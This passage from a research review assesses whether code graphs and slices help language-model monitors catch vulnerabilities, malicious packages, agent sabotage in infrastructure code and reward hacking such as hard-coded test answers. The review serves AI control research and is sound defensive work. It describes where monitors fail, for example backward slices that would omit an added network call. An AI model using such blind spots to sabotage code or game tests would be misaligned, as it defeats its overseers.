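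Independent evidence indicates that models find vulnerabilities less reliably in long files. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli, 2025) tested GPT-4o and five other models, all now old, on more than 750 vulnerable files from real projects. The files contained three common types of web flaw, such as database queries that run text supplied by an attacker. The models tended to miss flaws near the end of larger files. To check whether position was responsible, Sovrano and colleagues moved the same vulnerable lines within files of different sizes. Splitting the files into better-sized pieces, without using graphs, raised average recall by over 37%. Recall measures only the share of flaws found, and smaller pieces may also have caused more false alarms.

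Seeing a function without its file can also mislead a model. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) gives the example of a patched function that calls `erealloc`, a project's own version of the standard memory routine `realloc`. Without the definition of `erealloc`, GPT-4o assumed that the call might fail and return a null pointer, so it labeled the safe code vulnerable. The paper argues that most tests ignore this problem. But missing context would affect both plain function source and RepBench's graphs, because the graphs also leave out code outside the function.

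The size limit probably explains a few points at most. It clipped 47 of the 107 source prompts, and some of them may have lost the target function altogether. Suppose the model guessed on all 47 and got half of them right. To reach 54 correct answers overall, it would still have scored only about 56% on the prompts that fit. For that score to be 83%, the model would have had to get about four in five of the clipped prompts wrong, which is far worse than guessing.

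The effect of the solved examples is harder to assess. Short prompts had room for more of them, so graph prompts probably got more help. Stoltman and colleagues acknowledge this, but they don't report how many examples each input received or how accurate the model was with and without them.

Another easy test would keep the whole file and add one sentence naming the function to judge. An operator could also use the graph to shorten the source rather than replace it. *LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) does this by using the graph to choose which code the model sees.

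### Does source code make the graphs less useful?

Stoltman and colleagues also argue that source code distracts the model from the evidence in the graph, an effect they call context dilution. Their evidence is that prompts with both source and graphs averaged 69.4%, compared with 74.4% for graphs alone.

These averages mix different graphs. Half of the graph-only inputs are pairs of graphs, which did best, while two of the three combined inputs have only one graph. Adding source to the same graph lowers the score by much less than the gap between the averages. The score falls from 72.1% to 69.3% for the AST and from 69.0% to 65.7% for the PDG, and drops of about three points could easily be noise. The input with all three graphs has no version without source to compare it with.

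Adding graphs to source code raised accuracy by 12 points for the PDG, 16 for the AST and 20 for all three graphs together. The 20-point gain has an approximate interval of 7 to 33 points, while the interval for the PDG just includes zero. This is the more useful comparison when a monitor already reads source code, but even here the graphs might help mainly by showing the model which function to judge.

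The supposed dilution also depends on the type of flaw:

| Flaw | Functions | Source | AST + PDG | All graph-only inputs | All source-and-graph inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow | 56 | 53.8% | 84.6% | 77.8% | 65.8% |
| Double free | 23 | 50.0% | 72.7% | 64.6% | 76.2% |
| Use after free | 22 | 52.4% | 85.7% | 73.3% | 75.4% |

Adding source code to the graphs lowered the average only for integer overflows. For double frees, the combined prompts beat the graph-only ones by nearly 12 points and did slightly better than AST + PDG. Stoltman and colleagues suggest that the surrounding source helps the model follow the order in which a program releases memory. The groups are small, but the results are enough to reject a general rule that a monitor should get the graph instead of the code.

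### Taking the graphs away

A better way to measure what graphs add is to start with a system that has them and remove them. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VulTriage*, did this with GPT-4o on PrimeVul pairs. Their system always gives the model the function's source, so the comparison doesn't have RepBench's main problem. It adds three kinds of text:

- a description of the AST, CFG and DFG;
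- descriptions and code examples of up to two known types of vulnerability that might apply;
- a plain-language explanation of what the function does, which GPT-4o writes itself.

The structural description is closer to English than RepBench's rows. For a function that copies `len` bytes unless `len` exceeds a maximum, it lists the two possible execution paths and the outcome of the check on each. It also includes a "data chain" from the parameter `len` through the check to the copy. This chain shows the model that the program checks the value before using it, although it isn't strictly a data-flow path, because the check doesn't change `len`.

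Tang and colleagues removed each kind of text in turn on 131 pairs:

| Version | Pairs fully correct | Vulnerable functions caught | Patched functions flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55 | 84.0% | 44.3% | 69.8% |
| Without graph text | 42 | 76.3% | 50.4% | 63.0% |
| Without vulnerability descriptions | 45 | 82.4% | 55.7% | 63.4% |
| Without explanation | 42 | 77.9% | 59.5% | 59.2% |

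Without the graph text, accuracy fell by 6.9 points and F1 fell from 0.736 to 0.673. The model caught fewer flaws and raised more false alarms, so it was worse at telling the versions apart, not just more cautious. Tang and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.

This is better evidence for graphs than RepBench's larger number, but it has weaknesses. The complete system got 42% of these 131 pairs right but only 34% of the full 435. The sample may have contained easier pairs, which would help every version, or GPT-4o may have given unusually good answers in that run, which would help only the complete version and exaggerate the loss from removing any component. The experiment also removed the AST, CFG and DFG together, so it can't show whether control flow or data flow matters more.

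The explanation helped at least as much as the graphs and needs no analyser, since GPT-4o wrote it from the same source code that it then judged. A newer model that reasons at length before answering may already do something similar, in which case adding the explanation or the graphs would help less. Even the complete system flagged 54% of the patched functions on the full test set, so it would raise many false alarms as a monitor.

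In *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble*, Grasso, Liguori and colleagues (2026) compared source code and graphs directly for single functions, though with small models of 124 to 220 million parameters. They trained a separate model on each representation, using MegaVul, another collection of human-written C and C++ functions. Half of the functions in the test set were vulnerable.

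| Input | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| AST | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| CFG | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Majority vote of the three | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Weighted rule | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Source code was the best single input, narrowly ahead of the AST. When Grasso and colleagues removed names and values from the AST, its F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.67, which again suggests that much of a graph's value comes from the code it contains.

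The source, AST and CFG models made different mistakes, so combining them helped. A majority vote scored two points higher than the source model alone. A weighted rule, which flags a function if the source model flags it or if the AST and CFG models both do, reportedly scored five points higher than the source model.

That last result doesn't fit the rule, which keeps every function the source model flags and therefore all of its false alarms. For every 100 vulnerable functions, the source model catches 74 and raises about 29 false alarms. Even if the rule caught 79 and added no false alarms, its precision would be 79 out of 108, or 0.73, but the paper reports 0.77. The figures may come from different models or different sets of functions, but as they stand, only the two-point gain from voting is credible.

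Grasso and colleagues didn't test the ensemble with one representation removed, and none of their models used data flow. Removing either the AST or the CFG model would eliminate the weighted rule's advantage, because both have to agree to overrule the source model. On the reported figures, F1 would fall from 0.78 to 0.73. They also didn't test a vote among three source-code models, even though they had trained three. Such a vote often beats its members simply because they make different mistakes, so even the two-point gain may not come from the graphs.

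Grasso and colleagues' results by type of flaw disagree with RepBench's. Their source model did best on the groups that contain integer overflows, double frees and use-after-free errors. In RepBench, AST + PDG beat source by 23 to 33 points on those flaws. The two studies used very different models, and they also gave them very different source code to read, since Grasso and colleagues provided only the function.

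## Do slices help more than whole graphs?

Slices are probably better than written-out graphs for giving a model structural information, but the evidence is indirect because the experiments compare slices with other selections of source code rather than with graphs. In one experiment, a classifier judged 72.5% of functions correctly from slices and only 48.8% from full code. But its developers had trained it on slices, so the gap doesn't show how much slicing itself helps. A slice can also omit the harmful code if it starts from the wrong statement.

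### How slicing works

Researchers call the starting statement the slicing criterion. From it, a tool builds a backward slice in four steps:

1. Put the starting statement on a to-do list.
2. Take a statement off the list and add it to the slice.
3. Add every statement it directly depends on, through data or control, to the list, skipping any that have been there before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty, then print the slice in the original order.

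For a forward slice, step 3 adds the statements that directly depend on the current one instead.

The function below stores a reading in a buffer and warns if the reading is negative.

```c
1  int store(int *buf, unsigned size, unsigned slot, int raw)
2  {
3      int warnings = 0;
4      unsigned limit = size / sizeof(int);
5      int scaled = raw / 10;
6      if (raw < 0) {
7          warnings = 1;
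8          puts("negative reading");
9      }
10     if (slot < limit) {
11         buf[slot] = scaled;
12     }
13     printf("%d warnings\n", warnings);
14     return warnings;
15 }
```

Line 11 writes to memory, so a reviewer looking for overflows would start there.

| Line taken off the list | Data comes from | Control depends on | Lines added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 (`buf`, `slot`), 5 (`scaled`) | 10 | 1, 5, 10 |
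| 10 | 1 (`slot`), 4 (`limit`) | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 (`raw`) | 1 | none |
| 4 | 1 (`size`) | 1 | none |
| 1 | none | none | none |

With the braces that keep it readable, the slice is:

```c
1  int store(int *buf, unsigned size, unsigned slot, int raw)
2  {
4      unsigned limit = size / sizeof(int);
5      int scaled = raw / 10;
10     if (slot < limit) {
11         buf[slot] = scaled;
12     }
15 }
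```

The slice removes seven of the fifteen lines, including everything about warnings. Writing out the full dependence graph would take eleven rows of code and 22 dependencies, which is longer than the function itself and more than the 15 dependencies that RepBench's converter allows. A slice doesn't list the dependencies, so the model has to work them out again, but from a short piece of ordinary C.

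### How LLMxCPG makes and reads slices

*LLMxCPG* uses two fine-tuned models with 32 billion parameters each. One chooses what to slice, and the other judges the result.

The first model reads the code and writes queries in CPGQL, Joern's query language. The queries usually name a source, where a risky value comes from, and a sink, the operation where it could do damage. Joern then returns the data-flow paths between them. For a buffer overflow in a Linux wireless driver, the source was the length of a received frame, `len`, and the sink was a call to `skb_put`, which adds data to a packet buffer.

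A path can leave out code that the reader needs, such as the definition of a second string in a comparison. The system therefore finds the other variables on the path's lines and slices backwards from the path and those variables together. This cut the driver function from 85 lines to 18, which makes the bug much easier to spot. The bug is that the code compares `len` with the buffer size but then adds `len + ring->frameoffset` bytes.

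General-purpose models rarely wrote valid versions of these queries. DeepSeek-v3 produced a valid query for 132 of 1,278 test samples, and Qwen2.5-Coder did so for 19. To create training data, the researchers had DeepSeek-v3 write queries and ran them in Joern. If a query produced an error, they showed the model the error message and let it try up to two more times. After being fine-tuned on the queries that worked, Qwen2.5-Coder wrote a valid query for all 1,278 samples.

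The second model, based on QwQ-32B-Preview, learned from slices of 7,203 vulnerable and 5,741 safe samples. Some samples came from PrimeVul, and the rest from FormAI, a collection of C programs written by language models and labelled by a formal verification tool. The classifier estimates the probability that a slice is vulnerable. The researchers set a separate threshold for each dataset, using 20 labelled samples.

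| Test set | Code removed | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormAI, model-written programs | 78.7% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| PrimeVul, human-written functions | 67.8% | 72.5% | 100% | 45.0% |
| SVEN, human-written functions | 70.2% | 60.2% | 55.9% | 95.3% |
| ReposVul, human-written projects | 90.9% | 63.4% | 54.2% | 70.0% |
| Flaws published in 2025 | not reported | 60.0% | 59.2% | 64.4% |

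The best result is on model-written code, but the flaws in that code are accidental and the classifier had trained on similar programs. It had no training data from the last three sets, and its accuracy there was only 60% to 63%. Even the ReposVul figure looks too high, because the reported precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 55% on its 60 vulnerable and 60 safe samples.

On PrimeVul, the system caught 18 of 40 vulnerable functions and raised no false alarms on 40 safe ones. This is encouraging, but 40 safe functions are too few to show that the false-positive rate is low. It could be as high as 7%, or about 70 false alarms on 990 harmless changes. On SVEN, the system caught nearly every flaw but also flagged about three-quarters of the safe functions.

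The baselines on SVEN were four older detectors, with accuracies from 33% to 51%. The system had an F1 of 0.70, close to the 0.67 that a program would score on a balanced set by flagging everything. The best baseline had an F1 of 0.55, so the system's lead looks larger in F1 than in accuracy.

The researchers also rewrote the slices in ways that preserve what the code does. Removing comments changed nothing, because the slices contain none. The other changes sometimes mattered a good deal:

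- Renaming the parameters barely affected PrimeVul, but on SVEN it cut recall from 95% to 70%.
- Inserting code that never runs cut recall on PrimeVul from 45% to 32.5%.
- Moving the code into a separate function raised PrimeVul recall to 67.5%, but false alarms went from none to 13 out of 40.

These changes shouldn't alter a security verdict, so the classifier evidently still relies partly on superficial features. The researchers changed the slices and not the original source, so they didn't test the more vulnerable step, in which the query model would have to find the right path in disguised code.

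### Slicing or fine-tuning?

When the classifier read full code instead of slices, its accuracy fell from 81.5% to 67.6% on FormAI, from 72.5% to 48.8% on PrimeVul and from 60.2% to 50.8% on SVEN. These drops are weaker evidence for slicing than they seem, because the classifier was trained on slices and would probably do worse on any unfamiliar kind of input.

A fair comparison would need the same base model fine-tuned and tested on whole functions. *LLMxCPG* doesn't include that model, nor does it report how well QwQ-32B-Preview judges slices without fine-tuning. The base model also matters, since four models fine-tuned for the task ranged from 59.1% to 72.5% on PrimeVul.

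*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system in which training made far more difference than code selection. The system uses a code property graph to find a function's callers, the functions it calls and the global variables it uses. GPT-4.1 summarises these and picks the most relevant ones, and a 32-billion-parameter model learns from written explanations of why each function is vulnerable or safe. The full system scored 67.8% on PrimeVul. Removing the summaries and selection lowered the score by 2.4 points, while removing the training on explanations lowered it by 15.2.

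Li and colleagues also ran *LLMxCPG* on their own, larger PrimeVul test set, where it scored 50.4%, no better than guessing. That set includes flaws other than the memory errors LLMxCPG targets, such as missing permission checks, and Li and colleagues were presenting a competing system. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on the 72.5% score from 80 samples.

An experiment on deliberately harmful code gives cleaner evidence for slicing because it involved no fine-tuning. In *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B to judge 2,537 JavaScript packages, 1,453 of them malicious. They changed only the input and kept the model, prompt and threshold the same. The false-positive rates below are calculated from their precision and recall figures.

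| Input | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full source in 500-token pieces | 55.5% | 11% |
| Control-flow slice | 60.5% | 3.4% |
| Data-flow slice | 72.9% | 3.8% |

The data-flow slice keeps the paths along which a value travels from a source to a sensitive operation. The control-flow slice keeps all code that can run before that operation, even code that passes no value to it. Both slices gave higher recall and fewer false alarms than the full source, so the model separated malicious from benign packages better. But cutting source code every 500 tokens splits up lines that belong together, and the slices' advantage might be smaller with a model that could read whole files.

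### Slices, functions and files on the same cases

*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaMA 3.1 405B as a code reviewer, giving it a diff, a whole function or one of two kinds of slice. The test cases were C++ changes that had introduced costly faults at a video company. Judging by the percentages, there were 45 of them. Both kinds of slice start from the changed lines. The narrower one follows the variables that the code assigns, while the wider one also follows the values it reads and adds the signatures of the functions it calls.

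| Input | Faults found, one reviewer | Faults found after filtering | Wrong or irrelevant comments after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff | 23.7% | 11.1% | 90.1% |
| Whole function | 31.9% | 11.1% | 89.5% |
| Narrower slice | 37.0% | 20.0% | 75.4% |
| Wider slice | 39.3% | 20.0% | 78.0% |

For the filtered results, the same model acted as three reviewers, merged their comments and then checked the merged list in a separate step. It found 9 faults with slices and 5 with the other inputs. The difference is small in absolute terms, but slices also led to a smaller share of bad comments. With almost every input, the model found some faults that it missed with the others, so a slice can't completely replace the function.

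A slice seems to help less when it doesn't shorten the prompt. In *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026) had GPT-5-mini try to repair 500 Python bugs. Adding a slice around the faulty lines often made repairs less successful, while adding relevant files usually helped. The slice was only a list of line numbers, and the prompt still contained the complete files. These results may not apply to monitors, which have to find unknown bugs rather than repair known ones.

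Detecting some flaws requires more context than a narrow slice would keep. *Antaeus* (2026) looks for logic vulnerabilities, where an operation may be dangerous only because of how the rest of the application uses it. With Claude Opus 4.7, it found 20 such flaws, compared with 13 without information about each function's immediate surroundings and 11 without information about the wider repository. *Mono* (2025) reports a smaller benefit for general vulnerability detection, where the context it gathered raised paired detection rates by 1.5% to 7.2%.

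None of these experiments compares slices, whole functions and whole files using the same model and the same detection cases. *LLMxCPG* could have approximated this comparison on ReposVul, where slicing removes 91% of the code, but it reports no full-code result there.

### Choosing where to start

A detector can use known types of vulnerability to choose the statement where a slice starts. *Learning to Focus* (2025) describes two older detectors that do this. VulDeePecker starts from library calls associated with buffer and resource errors, and DeepWukong starts from operations such as array accesses and pointer dereferences.

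Fixed lists of dangerous functions are easy to evade, even by accident, because programmers often wrap those functions in their own. *LLMxCPG* examined 50 samples, and Joern's ready-made queries found none of the vulnerable ones. A model can write queries without a fixed list, but its queries can still miss the flaw. Three security experts reviewed the model's queries for the same 50 samples, half of which the classifier had judged wrongly. For the 25 misjudged samples, 40% of the queries targeted the wrong type of flaw and another 32% missed essential context. Even for the 25 samples judged correctly, about a quarter of the queries failed to capture the vulnerability pattern.

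Some tests make this step too easy. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) points out that several evaluations used code from around the place where developers later fixed a known flaw. A monitor reviewing a new change doesn't know where a later fix will be.

Nguyen and colleagues' slicer looked for calls to 256 sensitive functions, but it produced no slice for 44% of the malicious packages that called at least one of them. Some of these packages contained hidden code or generated code while running, and others hit a three-minute time limit. The 72.9% recall excludes these packages, and counting them as missed lowers it to about 41%.

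DeepWukong labels a function vulnerable if it can't make a slice. Applied to these packages, that rule would catch every malicious package without a slice, but it would also flag 67% of the benign packages. Nguyen and colleagues recommend running packages without a slice in a sandbox, where a tool can monitor their behavior, or having a model deobfuscate the code first.

An unfamiliar form of sabotage is even harder to catch. Suppose an agent changes line 8 of `store` so that it sends the reading to an outside server. Neither the memory write nor the return value depends on line 8, so backward slices from both would omit it and give the monitor only harmless code. The slices would include the new call only if the slicer also started from network calls.

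A tool that starts slicing from the changed lines, as Lu and colleagues do, doesn't have to guess what form the harm will take. Slicing in both directions would show what the new code relies on and what it affects. But if the agent deletes a check, the new version no longer contains the line to start from, so the tool would have to slice the old version instead. In a newly written program, every line is a changed line, so the slice would be the whole program.

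## Do graphs help detect deliberate sabotage?

The most direct evidence comes from infrastructure code. A monitor that read only the diff missed 11.6% of successful sabotage, while one that also received a structural comparison of the configuration before and after the change missed 3.5%. Both flagged 1% of harmless changes. But the test may have been small, and the comparison included more than graph edges. Other evidence comes from a graph classifier that isn't a language model and from detectors of human-written malware.

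### Comparing the configuration before and after

Files that configure servers and networks often use variables and shared templates, so a one-line edit can change many resources. A render is the complete configuration with the variables and templates filled in.

Two workshop papers from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, *Catching Infrastructure Sabotage When Coding Agents Are Insider Threats* and its companion *Democratizing Agent Deployment Safety*, present the information flow graph (IFG) monitor, which adds a structural comparison to the raw diff. The monitor uses fixed rules to compare renders from before and after the change and produce a "security delta". This step uses no language model, so the same two renders always give the same delta. A trusted model, which the operator believes will not help the agent cheat, then scores the change.

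Suppose an engineer edits a network setting that three databases share. The diff shows one altered line, but the change in the graph could show that all three databases are now reachable from outside the company. This may be an honest mistake, but it deserves review.

The tests took place in ControlArena, a set of environments for studying how to oversee untrusted agents.

| Monitor | Sabotage missed at 1% FPR | Needs training? |
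|---|---|---|
| Diff only | 11.6% | No |
| Diff and security delta (IFG) | 3.5% | No |
| Trained ensemble | 0.0% or "below 1%" | Yes |

The miss rates in *Catching Infrastructure Sabotage* cover only "successful in-scope sabotage", so they don't measure how often monitors would miss the kinds of harm that the test left out.

The ensemble is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees trained on labelled examples. It missed less sabotage than the IFG monitor in both abstracts, although they report its result differently. *Catching Infrastructure Sabotage* calls it the "strongest reported" ensemble from Async Control, which suggests that the figure comes from earlier work and perhaps from different attacks. The argument for the IFG monitor is mainly practical, because an organisation can use it without labelled examples of sabotage.

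Neither abstract gives a sample size or a confidence interval. If both untrained monitors reviewed the same attacks, the smallest number of attacks that fits both percentages is 86, with 10 missed by the diff-only monitor and 3 by IFG. The 95% confidence intervals for the miss rates would then be about 6% to 20% for the diff-only monitor and about 1% to 10% for IFG.

Those intervals overlap, but a paired comparison is more informative. If IFG caught every attack that the diff-only monitor caught plus seven more, two equally good monitors would differ this much by chance about 2% of the time. If the two monitors missed entirely different attacks, that probability would be about 9%. The actual test may have been several times larger, which would make the evidence for IFG's advantage stronger.

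The 1% false-positive rate is also uncertain, because testers set the threshold using a limited number of harmless changes. With 200 changes, for example, the threshold would depend on the two or three highest-scoring ones, and the false-positive rate in actual use could be as high as 3.6%.

### What the difference means for 100,000 changes

Suppose that agents submit 100,000 changes, of which 100 are sabotaged, and that the reported rates hold.

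| | Diff only | Diff and security delta |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged changes caught | about 88 | 96 or 97 |
| Sabotaged changes missed | about 12 | 3 or 4 |
| Harmless changes flagged | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Alarms opened per real case | 12.3 | 11.4 |

Reviewers would open nearly 1,100 changes with either monitor, and more than nine in ten alarms would be false. At ten minutes per change, the reviews would take around 180 hours. The delta finds eight more sabotaged changes for about one extra hour of review, which seems worthwhile if computing it takes few resources.

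This improvement does not reduce the reviewers' workload, however. An operator could instead raise the threshold until the IFG monitor also missed 12 attacks, which would reduce false alarms. The size of that reduction is unknown because both abstracts report misses at only one threshold.

### Why might the security delta help?

The obvious explanation is that the render gives the model information that isn't in the diff. A render depends on templates and settings in other files, so this is the case where even a model that read the diff perfectly could benefit from a tool's output.

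The fixed rules also bring in security expertise, because somebody had to decide which differences in a configuration matter. The model benefits from those decisions whether or not they are presented as a graph. Giving the model both renders and a written list of what to check, such as access controls, logging and network boundaries, could help separate the effect of the expertise from the effect of the graph. Neither abstract reports such a test. RepBench had nearly the opposite problem, since its graph prompts covered less code than its source prompts.

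It is also unclear how much the delta resembles the graphs of `read_at`. *Democratizing Agent Deployment Safety* describes it as control-flow and data-flow graph diffs, while the other abstract describes it as a delta between "artifacts". Infrastructure files mostly declare what should exist and don't execute line by line. Their most useful edges probably show relationships such as which service may read which database, rather than which comparison decides whether a line runs.

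Such files are also easier to analyse structurally than ordinary programs, because they often state permissions outright and have few of the pointers and indirect calls that leave gaps in a program's graphs. The result is therefore good evidence that comparing security properties before and after a change is useful, but weaker evidence that attaching a control-flow graph to a Python function would be.

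### Blocking changes before they take effect

With after-the-fact review, an infrastructure change may already be live while its alarm waits in a queue of 1,100. The IFG monitor can also run before deployment and roll back changes that look suspicious. According to *Democratizing Agent Deployment Safety*, the trained ensemble can't do this.

With rollback, the share of runs in which the agent completed both its assigned task and the sabotage fell from 73.1% to 5.0%. Honest task completion also fell, by 8 percentage points, though *Catching Infrastructure Sabotage* calls that number preliminary. Both results are needed to judge the monitor, because one that rolled back everything would bring the share of runs with completed sabotage to zero.

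Eight points is much more than the 1% of harmless changes flagged in the other test. The rollback test may have used a lower threshold, or the monitor may have judged each task several times. With eight independent checks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 7.7% of honest tasks would trigger at least one. Either way, an organisation that lost one honest task in twelve would probably be tempted to switch the monitor off.

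Neither abstract gives rollback results for the diff-only monitor. That monitor caught 88.4% of the sabotage in the first test, so rollback without a graph might have achieved most of the reduction.

### A classifier that reads only graphs

A graph-matching classifier for Python makes the final judgement without a language model. Its developer tested it on solutions to programming problems, also in ControlArena. For each problem, a weaker but trusted model writes a reference solution and a stronger, untrusted model writes the submission. A program turns both into code property graphs with syntax, control-flow and data-flow edges.

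A small neural network then searches the reference graph for a counterpart to each part of the submission. Parts without a counterpart count as suspicious, and a reviewer can use the network's weights to find the lines responsible. The network's classifier has only 0.7 million parameters.

The developer reports that the network caught 70% of backdoors with false positives limited to 2%. A Qwen language model with 72 billion parameters caught 8% at the same limit, although it was given the reference code and the task description while the network received only graphs. In the example above, the network would catch 70 sabotaged changes and the language model would catch 8, each with about 2,000 false alarms.

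This is a big difference, but it doesn't show that language models detect more when they get graphs, because the Qwen model never received one. The experiment also had only one language-model baseline, so it doesn't support the developer's conclusion that a larger model would fail too because the weakness lies in reading code as text. On a different task, the diff-only monitor for infrastructure code caught 88.4% from text at half the false-positive rate, so monitors can evidently detect some unsafe code from text alone.

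The baseline's score of 8% is also suspiciously low, only slightly better than the 2% of backdoors it would catch by flagging 2% of submissions at random. The scoring scale may partly explain this. If a model gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10, many harmless programs share the same score, and a strict budget can force the threshold above all of them and most of the harmful ones. The developer trained the network for this task but apparently only prompted the language model. A fair test would fine-tune a language model on the same pairs.

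The method needs a reference solution, which limits where it can be used. A trusted model can write one for a short, self-contained problem, but may not be able to for a large change to an existing project. If it could do that well, nobody would need the untrusted model. Two honest programmers can also solve the same problem with very different loops and branches, so unmatched parts aren't always a sign of sabotage.

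The developer lists other gaps. The experiments covered only Python, and nobody has tested the network on a second dataset or against attackers who know how it works. The network also misses backdoors that alter a single constant, because changing a constant doesn't change the graph's shape. A language model that receives the code along with the graph would at least have the constant in its input.

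### Malicious packages written by people

Researchers have run larger experiments on malicious packages, which attackers publish in the hope that programmers will install them. The harm is deliberate, as it is when an agent sabotages code, but a malicious package often has no other purpose, while an agent's sabotage is part of otherwise useful work. Detection rates for packages are therefore probably higher than they would be for sabotage by agents.

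*Efficient Code Analysis via Graph-Guided Large Language Models* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to decide which parts of a Python package a language model should examine. The graph built by its system, GMLLM, is coarser than those of `read_at`. Its nodes are files, classes and functions, and each edge means that one defines, inherits from, decorates or calls another. It has no edges between individual statements.

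Each node also has a row of zeros and ones showing which sensitive behaviours it matches, such as contacting a network. A language model wrote most of the rules for matching these behaviours. A graph neural network, which combines information from each node and its neighbours, is then trained on packages labelled malicious or benign.

To find the parts that matter in a package the network has flagged, the system gives every node and edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

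L = −log p(malicious) + λ₁ · (total weight) + λ₂ · (average entropy of the edge weights)

The first term favours the parts of the graph that make the network predict "malicious", the second favours keeping as little of the graph as possible, and the third pushes the edge weights towards 0 or 1. GPT-4o then receives the 20 highest-scoring edges, with the nodes they connect, and gives a verdict.

By design, this selection favours the parts of a package that look most incriminating, even when the package is harmless, so the prompt warns GPT-4o not to call a package malicious because of a single suspicious behaviour. If packages that the network clears never reach GPT-4o, the language model can remove false alarms but can't catch malicious packages that the network missed.

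Gao and colleagues tested the system on MalCP, their own collection, which contains 1,659 malicious packages. The false-positive rates below are calculated from their figures for benign packages.

| Version | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 90.4% | 89.3% | 8.7% |
| GMLLM without behaviour rules | 88.7% | 87.1% | 10.0% |
| GMLLM with common rules only | 91.9% | 90.4% | 7.0% |
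| Graph network alone | 92.2% | not reported | not reported |
| Complete GMLLM | 95.6% | 95.3% | 4.1% |

In the second row, the graph without the rules led to slightly worse results than giving GPT-4o the package directly. Adding the rules raised accuracy by seven points, so most of the benefit seems to depend on knowing which behaviours are sensitive. The fixed rules in the IFG monitor may matter for the same reason. The language model still contributed, since the complete system made 44% fewer errors than the network alone.

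Nearly all of the improvement for malicious code came from large packages. GPT-4o alone caught 67% of the large malicious packages, and GMLLM caught 87%. On medium-sized packages, GPT-4o alone caught 98%, and GMLLM did about one percentage point worse. GMLLM cut the average input for a large package from roughly 251,000 tokens to 640, so here too the graph may help mainly by removing irrelevant text.

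Showing more of the graph did not help much. With 50 edges instead of 20, recall rose from 95.3% to 96.0%, but the false-positive rate rose from 4.1% to 6.0%. With 10 edges, both measures were worse than with 20. Gao and colleagues chose 20 after seeing these results on MalCP, so the headline figure is slightly inflated.

The choice of language model mattered more. The graph method improved both GPT-4o and Llama 3, but only GPT-4o became usable. Llama 3 alone caught under half of the malicious packages and flagged three-quarters of the benign ones. With the graph method, it caught 97.7% of the malicious packages but still flagged nearly a third of the benign ones.

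The paper isn't entirely clear about what input the models received. It describes the input as nodes, edges and the nodes' source code, but according to the printed prompt, the input contains only node names and call relationships. The prompts average 640 tokens, including instructions, which leaves little room for code. If the models received mostly names and calls, GMLLM would be closer to a pure graph monitor than the paper's description suggests.

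*MalTotal* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of irrelevant text more cleanly, in a pilot with 250 malicious projects in five programming languages. DeepSeek-V3 judged each project from the whole repository, from the files containing sensitive calls, or from a short slice prepared by hand.

| Input | Too long to analyse | Missed among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Whole repository | 25.2% | 4.1% |
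| Files with sensitive calls | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| Hand-made slice | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Working back from the percentages for each language gives only nine misses with repositories, nine with files and one with slices. JavaScript accounts for seven of the nine misses with repositories and seven of the nine with files. For the other languages, the model seldom missed anything that fitted into the prompt, so length was the main obstacle.

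The hand-made slices are a best case, because the people who made them already knew where the malicious code was. The pilot also contained no harmless projects, so a model that labelled everything malicious would have scored perfectly. Zhao and colleagues then automated the slicing, using control dependences, data dependences and chains of calls. The full system averaged an F1 of 93.1% across the five languages. It also cut the cost of analysing 2,168 repositories from $86.25 to $5.19, which matters for reviewing every change an agent makes.

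False alarms remain the bigger obstacle to using such detectors as monitors. On MalCP, which has somewhat more benign packages than malicious ones, about 95% of GMLLM's alarms are correct. But if 100 of 100,000 changes were sabotaged, the same detection and false-positive rates would give about 95 catches and 4,100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 44 would be real. Gao and colleagues cite earlier research in which package repository administrators wanted a false-positive rate below 0.1%, about a fortieth of GMLLM's rate.

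Checking each case that the graph flags can reduce false alarms. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for a related problem that involves no sabotage. Agents can load "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts, and two harmless skills may become unsafe when the output of one feeds the other. When a graph alone selected chains of skills as dangerous, only 18.2% of them proved exploitable with one language model. The full system also replays the flow of information and has a language model check that a realistic task could link the skills, and 85.6% of the chains it selected were exploitable.

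## What does reward hacking look like in a program graph?

Some reward hacks leave clear patterns in a program's graphs. If a function recognises a test input and returns a stored answer, no data path leads from its input to its output. If an agent replaces the function that checks its work, the graph connects the final check to code the agent wrote. But legitimate code can produce both patterns, and language-model judges already catch most stored answers in short programs. They do worse when the agent tampers with the tests, so structure might help more there. No published experiment seems to compare a reward-hacking monitor given program graphs or an analyser's findings with the same monitor given only source code, although a recent one would be easy to miss.

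### A stored answer for a known input

Special-casing means recognising particular test inputs and returning the expected answers for them. The Python function below should return the median of a list, which is the middle value after sorting. Instead, it returns a hard-coded answer for one list and 0 for every other list.

```python
1  def median(nums):
2      result = 0
3      if nums == [7, 1, 4]:
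4          result = 4
5      return result
```

An honest version sorts the list and, if its length is even, averages the two middle values:

```python
1  def median(nums):
2      s = sorted(nums)
3      mid = len(s) // 2
4      result = s[mid]
5      if len(s) % 2 == 0:
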